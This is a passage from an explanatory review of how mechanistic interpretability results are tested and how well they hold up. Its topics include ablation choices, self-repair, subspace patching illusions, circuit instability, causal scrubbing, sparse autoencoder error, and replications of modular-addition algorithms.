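| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of this kind and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. They then varied three of those choices on the IOI circuit.

The first choice was whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node, such as an attention head, changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores. When token positions were also specified, which matched the original hypothesis most closely, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the isolated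 circuit favored "Mary" more strongly than the full model did.

Resampling from sentences with three unrelated names gave lower faithfulness scores than averaging over such sentences, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring the circuit's token positions consistently lowered the score. Averaging over more sentences raised it.

Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit did better when the opening clause named John first than when it named Mary first. An average near 100% can hide errors in both directions. For example, if the full model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 1 on one and 7 on the other, both formulas give exactly 100%.

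Two other circuits showed similar sensitivity. One recalls which of three sports a famous player plays, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. When Miller and colleagues replaced activations throughout the model with averages, its accuracy was about one third, the same as guessing. When they resampled activations from prompts about players of other sports, accuracy fell to zero, because the inserted activations carried a wrong answer. The second ablation therefore sets a lower baseline, and a circuit must counteract the wrong answer to restore the right one.

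Researchers usually cannot check which ablation reveals the true circuit, but they can with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into transformer weights. Miller and colleagues used a compiled model that outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

One connection in this model carries only token positions to an attention head. Resampling its activation from another sequence leaves the positions unchanged, so the ablation has no effect and the connection does not belong in the circuit. But replacing the activation with zeros removes the positions, and by that test the connection does belong. Both answers are correct, so the circuit depends on the ablation method even though the program is known exactly.

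Arthur Conmy and others had earlier used this model to test three automatic methods for finding circuits. The methods relied on resampling activations, but the answer key was based on setting activations to zero, and no method matched it fully. Miller and colleagues switched to an answer key based on resampling and adapted two of the methods to score edges directly. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

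The choice of ablation also affects results for the IOI circuit. Zero ablation includes the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, whereas average ablation mostly leaves that mechanism intact and isolates the choice between names. The original 87% is still a correct measurement, but only for one type of ablation and one way of averaging. This narrows the claim that the circuit accounts for most of the model's behavior on the task. It affects the claim that name movers copy names less, because their weights also support that claim.

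### Self-repair

An ablation can also mislead because the rest of the network responds to it. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in the IOI circuit at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup name movers compensated.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of response in a seven-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each attention layer and MLP in turn by resampling its output from other prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output contributes to the score of the model's top prediction. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers change in response.

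If ablation only did damage, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. In simplified form,

$$\text{fall in score} = \text{direct effect} - \text{compensation}$$

When a middle layer was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. If the layer normally adds 4 to the score, later layers restore 2.8, and the score falls by 1.2.

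The compensation had two sources. First, a later attention layer increased its contribution. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues show, layer 20 took over part of the work of an earlier one. Second, some late MLPs that normally reduce the score of the top prediction reduced it less after the ablation, which offset part of the loss without duplicating what the missing layer did.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. McGrath and colleagues later found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it, though it could still contribute in GPT-2. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components. They studied only whole layers and one kind of prompt, so the 70% figure is not a general correction factor for ablations.

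Self-repair makes it harder to decide whether a circuit is complete. If a network has two parallel routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit containing only one of them would score 100% on faithfulness. A researcher can expose the omission by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full network and comparing the results. When the heads in the included route are removed, the circuit fails but the full network still reaches the answer through the other route.

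Wang and colleagues ran this test on the IOI circuit. Removing random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, produced only small gaps. When they searched for the worst case, they found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's normal logit difference of 3.56. The circuit accounts for ordinary runs much better than for runs with components removed, which every ablation study relies on.

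### Patching a single direction

Patching a whole layer or head is a blunt intervention, since each contains many features. Subspace patching changes only one direction. For a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, it replaces the activation $\mathbf{b}$ with

$$\mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{b} + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{b})\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation from another prompt. If the output changes as if the feature had changed, it is tempting to conclude that the network stores the feature along $\mathbf{v}$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed why this can be wrong.

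Their simplest example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

$$\mathbf{h} = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The first unit also holds $x$ but is disconnected from the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input.

Take an input of 1, so that $\mathbf{h} = (1, 0, 1)$, and patch in information from an input of 5, where $\mathbf{h} = (5, 0, 5)$. Patching $h_1$ alone has no effect because nothing reads it. Patching $h_2$ alone has no effect because both values are zero. But patching along $\mathbf{v} = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$, which lies halfway between them, adds 2 to each:

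$$\mathbf{h}' = (3,\, 2,\, 1), \qquad y = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output is now 5, the same as if the patch had replaced $h_3$, even though the patch did not change $h_3$. The disconnected unit's value differed between the two inputs, and the patch carried that difference into the dormant unit.

Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden activations and a matrix that turns them into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers and had no significant role in the original IOI study. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. They wanted the patch to make the model act as if Mary and John had swapped places in the opening clause.

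They also applied DAS to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. At 100%, the correct and wrong names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name's logit is higher.

| Patch | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
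| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction inside an MLP removed almost half the model's preference for the right answer, even though patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened that preference. Most of the direction's effect vanished when they deleted its disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself. The residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect after the same deletion. A direction calculated separately, from what shifts the name movers' attention, also worked in the residual stream, with an effect of 111.5%. Subspace patching can therefore find a real signal, but a successful patch is not enough to show that it has found one.

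Zhengxuan Wu and others disputed the term "illusion" in a 2024 reply. The toy network gives a reason for caution about the term. Makelov and colleagues note that the axes of its hidden layer can be rotated so that the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal, while the other two axes form a disconnected and dormant pair. Which description looks natural therefore depends only on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues argue in response that such a rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

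The MLP may instead contain two signals about position that normally cancel out, and the patch disturbs only one. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their argument implies that almost every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair, but their measurements do not rule it out in this layer. In either case, the patch gives the MLP an influence on the answer that it does not have in a normal run.

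The same geometry may help explain why Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact can succeed even in weights that do not seem to hold it. Patching one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight change that ROME makes, so an edit could work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

### Repeating the search for a circuit

Automatic methods let researchers vary how they find a circuit as well as how they test it. Many studies find circuits with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much patching each edge would change the output. They then keep the edges with the largest estimates. To compare two circuits, they use the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

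*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) first measured how much the effect of a single edge varies between prompts. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the variation was typically about half the edge's average effect. With estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), it often exceeded the average. A circuit built from such scores will depend on which prompts are in the dataset.

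They then drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling its prompts with replacement, and searched for a circuit each time. Across three tasks and three models with up to about a billion parameters, the average Jaccard index was 0.561. The average was 0.790 with fresh prompts from the same generator and 0.799 with paraphrases. The paraphrase figure leaves out one of the tasks, so it is not exactly comparable with the other two.

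Changing the search settings had a larger effect. In one comparison, the task was to complete a range of years with a later year. In a Llama model, two versions of the method found circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Each circuit disagreed with the full model on only about a fifth of prompts. On IOI, the Jaccard index between circuits in the same model was as low as 0.071, but these circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. They provide little evidence on whether one behaviour has several good explanations, because none of them explains it well.

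Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from the stronger claim that no amount of data could single out one circuit. Better estimates or larger datasets might remove some of the variation they measured.

### A preregistered grid of choices

Two circuits can have different edges and still support the same conclusion, so *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often the conclusion changes. The EU's AI Act motivated this work because it requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and two competent auditors should be able to file compatible accounts of the same system.

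Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and varied the search method, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt variant and random seed, taking all the options from published work. This gave 15,840 combinations for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, after one search method failed to run. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about where its heads and MLPs are (early, middle or late layers) and how widely the computation spreads (sparse, moderate or distributed).

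The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different claims:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of combinations that lead to claim $c$, and $N$ is the total. If five of ten analyses point to early layers, four to late layers and one to the middle, then $F = 1 - (20 + 12 + 0)/90 \approx 0.64$.

In the real grid, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the combinations. The second most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%. The metric was the most influential single choice, but standardising it still left a flip rate of 59.4%.

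Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Mahale removed size from the claim, leaving only the layers, and compared circuits of equal size. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of matching sizes, so the search was finding circuits that were more consistent than chance.

Circuit size also explains why random circuits misleadingly looked more consistent than real ones in the pooled data (67.7% against 73.2%). Large random circuits touch every head and MLP in the model, so they always lead to the same claim. At equal size, real circuits are more consistent, mainly because of those with 200 edges or fewer.

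The headline figure of 73.2% therefore overstates how often analysts would disagree about comparable circuits, and 27.1% is the fairer number. The 27.1% figure still depends on an unusual sample. Over half of the combinations (52.3%) produced no circuit that passed the threshold, and one of the four metrics accounts for about half of the combinations that did produce one. A third of the passing circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right on only about half the examples. Mahale tested one model and one task, and by August 2026 had planned a replication on Pythia-160m but not run it.

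### Different circuits, same computation

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with different edges can be interchangeable. In their main task, which tested copying, the model receives a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to continue it. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

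The average overlap between circuits from different word-frequency bands ranged from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. Repeating the search within one band gave almost the same overlap, 0.39 in the largest model, so most of the difference between circuits came from noise in the search rather than from the models processing rare and common words differently.

Makou and colleagues next took the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found only for one band. If the added edges were specialised, they should help mainly on that band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, which is 97% as much. In every model, the gain on the other bands was at least 81% as large. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most 0.028. When the researchers swapped activations between bands, the output followed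 the inserted activation at least 94% of the time in every model except the smallest.

To check that their test doesn't always find circuits interchangeable, the researchers built a case where it shouldn't. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Edges specific to one task gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer ratio of −0.06.

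In the largest model, circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% accuracy on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% on common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the others' edges. On a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, edges again transferred well between frequency bands, but the asymmetry mostly reversed.

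Mahale argues that the IOI circuits in the grid cannot be interchangeable in this way, because they succeed on different examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the circuits' accuracy would produce by chance, was only 0.015. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because circuits that guess will succeed on different examples whether or not they share a mechanism, and two accurate circuits can share a mechanism but differ in their few errors.

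The two studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues kept the search method, threshold and ablation fixed within each model, and most of their circuits retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy. The grid varied the ablation, which can change the task, as happened in the compiled model. It also relied on EAP and related methods. When Makou and colleagues tried one of these at the same circuit sizes, it recovered 2% to 15% of accuracy in all but the smallest model, while their own method recovered 79% to 99%. Some of the disagreement in the grid may therefore come from circuits that do not perform the task. Testing each circuit under the other settings would help separate these from working alternatives.

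## Measurements of how much an explanation covers

Wang and colleagues called one of GPT-2 small's attention heads a negative name mover because it lowers the score of the name it attends to. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing later studied this head on ordinary text and found that it also lowers the scores of many other words, when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text. The original label fits sentences like the one with Mary and John, but it leaves out much of what the head does.

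The broader account, copy suppression, is also incomplete. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue between researchers, one participant reports that copy suppression explains 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The figure drops to between 30% and 40% with a more specific account of what makes the head attend to a word.

Such percentages depend on two reference points. If $L$ is the model's loss, a measure of its average prediction error, the usual score is

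$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

$L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss when a component's information is removed, and $L_{\text{explained}}$ is the loss when only the information named in the explanation is kept. The faithfulness scores for the Mary circuit are based on the same idea. Researchers can also measure an explanation's error in reconstructing the activations, count the inputs it fits, or test it on inputs unlike those used to find it. An explanation can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

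### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) to derive tests automatically from hypotheses, so that researchers would not have to invent a new test each time. A hypothesis must specify which parts of the network matter, what each computes and which parts feed into which. The algorithm then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference.

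Suppose a network reads three numbers and has to report whether the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher proposes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. Everything else is supposed to be irrelevant, including the third number. To test this on (5, 6, 7), where the right answer is "yes", the algorithm works backwards from the output:

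1. It picks a random input for which D should also have the value "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For A, it picks an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as one that starts with 4. For B, it picks one that agrees on the second number, such as one with a 2 in the middle.
3. It takes everything the hypothesis calls irrelevant from random inputs, including the numbers that A and B are supposed to ignore.
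4. It runs the network on this patchwork and scores the output against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

A should find a number greater than 3 and B should not, so D should still give "yes". If A also depends on the third number, the patchwork scrambles that information and the average score over many runs falls.

Redwood Research replaced activations with resampled ones, rather than with zeros or averages, because the network produces the resampled activations itself on other inputs. Resampling keeps the values in their usual range and removes only their connection to the current input.

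### Induction heads

In the standard account, induction heads continue patterns in a text with the help of a previous-token head, as they do in the Mary circuit. If a story contains the name "Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley", the previous-token head marks "ley" as following "urs". When "urs" appears again, an induction head finds that mark and raises the score for "ley" as the next token.

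*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes a test of this account on a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The researchers measured the loss only at tokens after which induction often helps. Resampling the whole output of the model's two induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the scores are shares of this 0.053 increase.

An attention head compares a query with a key at each earlier token and copies a value from the tokens whose keys match. In the standard account, an induction head's query and value come straight from the word embeddings, and its key comes from the previous-token head. Tested separately, the claims about the query, key and value recovered 51%, 79% and 90%. Tested together, they recovered only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

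The researchers then revised the hypothesis four times:

| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| The query and key can also use the last three tokens | 76% |
| The previous-token head and three heads that attend to repeats of the current token run unaltered | 91% |
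| Last three tokens, with those three heads treated in the query as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

The researchers regarded the last version as progress despite its lower score. Letting a head run unaltered does not explain what it does, and leaving the whole network unaltered would recover 100% while explaining nothing. Readers therefore need to know how specific a hypothesis is to interpret its score.

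This narrows the standard account, at least in this model. The heads do continue patterns, but they draw on several sources that the account leaves out. One participant in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* points out that the first paper on induction heads found a term in a head's weights that performs induction, but "did not show that this was all the head was doing." A second paper identified induction heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, which also does not rule out other functions. Readers who took "induction head" as a full description went beyond what these papers had shown. The participants in the dialogue roughly estimate that a program for strict induction would recover 10% to 20% of such a head's effect.

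### Matching brackets

Redwood Research's second test used a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It classifies 99.99% of randomly generated strings correctly. A string is balanced if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones and, reading from right to left, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. The researchers had already found by other methods that the model seemed to check the first condition with two heads and the second with a third.

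The researchers set 0% at the network's loss with shuffled labels, 4.30, and 100% at its normal loss, 0.0003. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the difference between them, and 93% once they added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket.

Redwood Research next specified where the heads get their information. Doing this for the first two heads lowered the score from 93% to 88%. For the third head, the score fell to 77%, then rose to 84% when the researchers accounted for an earlier head's slight attention to brackets it was supposed to ignore. With both mechanisms specified, the score was 72%, and Redwood Research concluded that the hypothesis was "subtly incorrect in several ways".

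The explanation's score of 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced", which is the share of balanced strings in the test data, would have a loss of 0.57 and score 87%. The explanation is more accurate than always answering "unbalanced", at 82% compared with 74%. Its loss is still high because the network with resampled activations makes some very confident mistakes, which this kind of loss penalises heavily. The explanation does capture part of the mechanism, but the 72% score is a poor measure of how large a part.

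A score can also rise for the wrong reason. The researchers went back to the 77% version and divided the third head's input into several parts, sampling each part from a different string. This made the hypothesis more specific and should have made it harder to satisfy, but the score rose to 84%. Some strings contain signs of imbalance that the hypothesis does not include, and mixing parts from different strings diluted those signs. The researchers did not count this as a real improvement.

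Redwood Research had warned about such cases, and about hypotheses that omit components working against the right answer. If an explanation of the Mary task left out the negative name movers, for example, the remaining heads could seem to account for more of the model's performance than they do. To expose such omissions, Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most.

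The test also cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. A comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* explains that it can sometimes distinguish two algorithms with the same output. A hypothesis that treats sorting as one step will pass whether the network uses quicksort or merge sort, but a hypothesis that assigns the steps of quicksort to separate parts of the network should fail if the network uses merge sort.

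Some months after publication, one of the method's creators wrote about the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The creator proposed still using them to search for explanations, but judging the results by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

The choice of reference points matters more in large models. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argued that GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4's performance when measured from a model whose components are replaced by averages. An explanation could therefore recover a high percentage of GPT-4's performance without covering anything that GPT-4 can do and GPT-2 cannot. The participant roughly estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5. Another participant replied that some of the missing performance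 might come from the disruption an ablation causes rather than from an undiscovered mechanism.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An SAE's reconstruction does not quite match the original activation. To measure how much this error worsens the model's predictions, researchers replace the activation with the reconstruction and run the rest of the model. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports the result as "loss recovered", a score that is 0% when the activation is replaced with zeros and 100% when the reconstruction is perfect.

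Comparing against zeros makes this an easy test, because replacing activations with zeros can destroy information that every later layer needs. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 11.0 when the activations are replaced by zeros, and 3.2 when they are replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE has recovered 97.5% of the difference. But loss falls slowly as language models scale up, so a gap of 0.2 can separate a model from one trained with far less computing power.

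In 2024, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on GPT-4 and used training compute to measure how much of the model it captured. *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reports that passing the model's activations through the SAE reduced its performance to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. OpenAI cautioned that the "sparse autoencoder does not capture all the behavior of the original model." It added that many features were hard to interpret and that it had no good way to check the interpretations.

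A larger dictionary lowers the error, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cautions against comparing dictionaries of different sizes by their error, because more directions make a low error easier to achieve. Some of the error may not consist of missing features. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size. The unpredictable half seemed to contain fewer unlearned features, and SAEs trained on it did worse, but it still accounted for a proportional share of the rise in the model's loss. Solving for the active features more carefully on each input barely reduced this half.

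The usual measure of reconstruction can hide much of the error. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. These values often depend little on the text, but they can account for nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, separated the direction with the most variance from everything else, which they call content. If $w_1$ is that direction's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction is

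$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\,U_{\text{direction}} + (1 - w_1)\,U_{\text{content}}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, content was only about 0.11% of the variance. The SAE reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly but left 33% of the content variance unexplained. The unexplained share of the total variance was therefore about $0.0011 \times 0.33 \approx 0.0004$, so the SAE's variance explained could be 99.96%. Across the models studied, standard SAEs with 64 active features left between 12% and 33% of the content variance unexplained.

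Delisle and Tan then trained SAEs on activations without the dominant direction and added it back afterwards. This cut the content error by 33.9% in Qwen but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested, so most of the remaining error has another cause. Published SAEs are often less affected than theirs, because many SAE developers normalise the activations first. In Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, the unexplained fraction is about 2.1 times as large outside the dominant direction as overall.

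### Unfamiliar inputs

All of these scores are averages over a particular set of texts and may not hold for other inputs. In 2023, Dan Friedman and others trained transformers on nested brackets and on code completion, then simplified the networks' internal representations with methods such as dimensionality reduction and clustering. The simplified versions could match the originals on familiar inputs but followed them less closely on new kinds of input, such as deeper nesting. Sometimes the original handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified version failed, and sometimes the simplified version did better.

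This could happen with dimensionality reduction, which keeps the directions with the most variance. For example, a direction might be active only when brackets are nested more than ten deep, in a training set where one string in a thousand is that deep. The direction adds almost nothing to the variance, so the simplification drops it and still matches the network on nearly every training string. But that direction might determine every answer on a test set of deeply nested strings.

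An attempt to explain how Llama-2 chat models avoid a forbidden word also proved limited on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers asked factual questions, such as which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, and told the model not to use a particular word. Forbidding the right answer lowered its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. In the seven-billion-parameter model, the researchers traced this effect to 35 of the 1,057 components that contribute directly to the output.

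Finding that 3% of the components accounted for the suppression was a good start by the standards of circuit research, but explaining what those components did was much harder. Seven were MLPs, which the researchers set aside because there was little earlier work to build on. The other 28 were attention heads that differed in what they attended to and how they affected the output. Even the strongest did not reliably suppress the forbidden word when considered alone. Some lowered the score of whatever they attended to, which sometimes included allowed words.

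The researchers used this weakness to build a prompt that makes the model answer incorrectly. When they forbade the word "floor", the model still correctly answered "California". When they also told it that it was an assistant "from California", it answered "Bay". The prompt was fragile, and a second copy of the same model behaved differently. They found no equivalent for the 70-billion-parameter version, although they did not search hard.

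They described the project as mostly a failure and suggested that some behaviour may have no simple explanation. They called this a conjecture, and the evidence for it is weak, because one team's failure to explain 35 components does not show that nobody could. Their incomplete explanation still correctly predicted a mistake the model would make, and many explanations with high scores have never been tested in this way.

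In 2025, Anthropic researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These graphs trace how features inside a model influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The researchers added that their published examples were successes, and that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is a useful correction for readers who have seen only those examples, but it is a judgement about prompts the researchers chose themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often the method would work on a random sample.

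### Rechecking expert labels

Researchers often name an attention head after the first pattern they notice in it, and later researchers may repeat the name without checking how often the pattern holds. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* while testing whether an AI agent could label circuit components. They used six circuits that experts had already identified and described. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, ran its own experiments on each component and described the component's function. GPT-5 then judged which of the experts' descriptions each of the agent's descriptions matched.

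The agent did fairly well, but no better than a version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments. Agreement with the experts was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because Claude could recite the heads of the Mary circuit and their functions from memory. Claude still used the experimental results, since its accuracy on that circuit fell sharply when the researchers shuffled most of them.

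Some of the disagreements came from the experts' labels. An earlier study of the indirect-object task had labelled one head in Pythia-160m a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, and it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label came from work on a single task, so this result limits how far the label generalises more than it contradicts the original analysis. But the agent had not found the pattern consistently in its own experiments either.

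The other example involves a seven-billion-parameter Llama model that keeps track of objects in boxes. Each prompt contains several statements, such as "the apple is in Box F", followed by a question about what one of the boxes contains. The experts had labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 prompts. The heads attended most to the correct object on between 2% and 90% of prompts, and 28 of the 40 did so on fewer than half. One head attended most to the correct object on 17% of prompts, and its output most favoured a wrong object from the prompt on 66%.

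The label still has some use. One of the prompts lists seven objects, and a head choosing at random would pick the right one about 14% of the time, so many of the weaker heads still do better than chance. Several unreliable heads can also produce a reliable answer together if they make different mistakes. Another test replaced a head's output with one from a different prompt. For any head, this raised the probability of the right answer by at least one percentage point in no more than 18% of cases, so the heads' original outputs seldom lowered that probability by much.

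Haklay and colleagues also tested the experts' groupings without using their descriptions. They swapped weights between pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, assuming that heads with the same function should be nearly interchangeable. They calculated a silhouette score, which is positive when heads are closer to members of their own group than to members of other groups. In the box-tracking circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.17, compared with −0.24 for random groups and an average of −0.13 for the agent's. The experts had apparently grouped heads with similar functions, even though "value fetcher" poorly describes what many of them do individually.

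## Replications on other models, seeds and data

Most interpretability findings come from a single trained network. Training begins with random weights, so a second run on the same data with a different random seed produces different weights and possibly a different way of solving the task. To check, researchers have to train the network again or repeat the analysis on another one. This takes a lot of compute for language models but little for networks that only learn arithmetic, so the most thorough replications concern very small networks.

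### Adding numbers on a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out its method from the weights. The network places each number on a circle and adds the angles.

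With 12 numbers, each step around the circle is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network stores these positions as coordinates, (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1), and combines them using the trigonometric rules for sums:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y = 0.5 \times 0 - (-0.866) \times 1 = 0.866$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y = -0.866 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$$

These are the coordinates of 30°, the position of 1. Each possible answer then gets a score equal to the cosine of its angle from this position. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.866, which is close. The network therefore repeats the calculation on other circles with different step sizes. On a circle with steps of 150°, 0 and 2 score −0.866. Across both circles, the right answer has a total score of 2, and every other answer has a total of at most 1.

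Nanda and colleagues' network used five such circles. Removing the circles' frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved it. A weighted sum of cosines explained 95% of the variance in the output scores. Results were broadly similar with more layers, other prime numbers and different amounts of training data.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second algorithm after changing the architecture. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, and in some of them they fixed the attention weights so that every token counted equally. The clock algorithm needs attention to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers. Without it, the network averaged the two points instead. For 10 and 3, this gives

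$$\left(\frac{0.5 + 0}{2},\; \frac{-0.866 + 1}{2}\right) = (0.25,\, 0.067)$$

which lies at an angle of 15° from the centre. All pairs that add up to 1 have their average on the same line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of a pizza. Doubling the angle gives 30° again. A network can approximate this step with absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily.

Both algorithms can give the right answers, but they predict different scores. If $w$ is the angle of one step,

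$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for any two numbers, while the pizza's score depends on how far apart the numbers are. For example, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both equal 1 (mod 12), but the pizza scores that answer 0.97 for the first sum and 0.26 for the second. When the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, such as 4 and 10, their average is the centre of the circle, which gives no information about the sum.

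Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. One circle alone gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, but three together did so for 91.4%, because each worked for some of the pairs where the others failed.

They then varied how much of the normal attention the network kept. Networks switched quite abruptly from pizza to clock as attention increased, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Many networks fitted neither description well. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers represented the numbers on circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

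Nanda and colleagues' account of their own network still holds, but it does not generalise, because small transformers do not reliably discover the clock algorithm when they learn modular addition.

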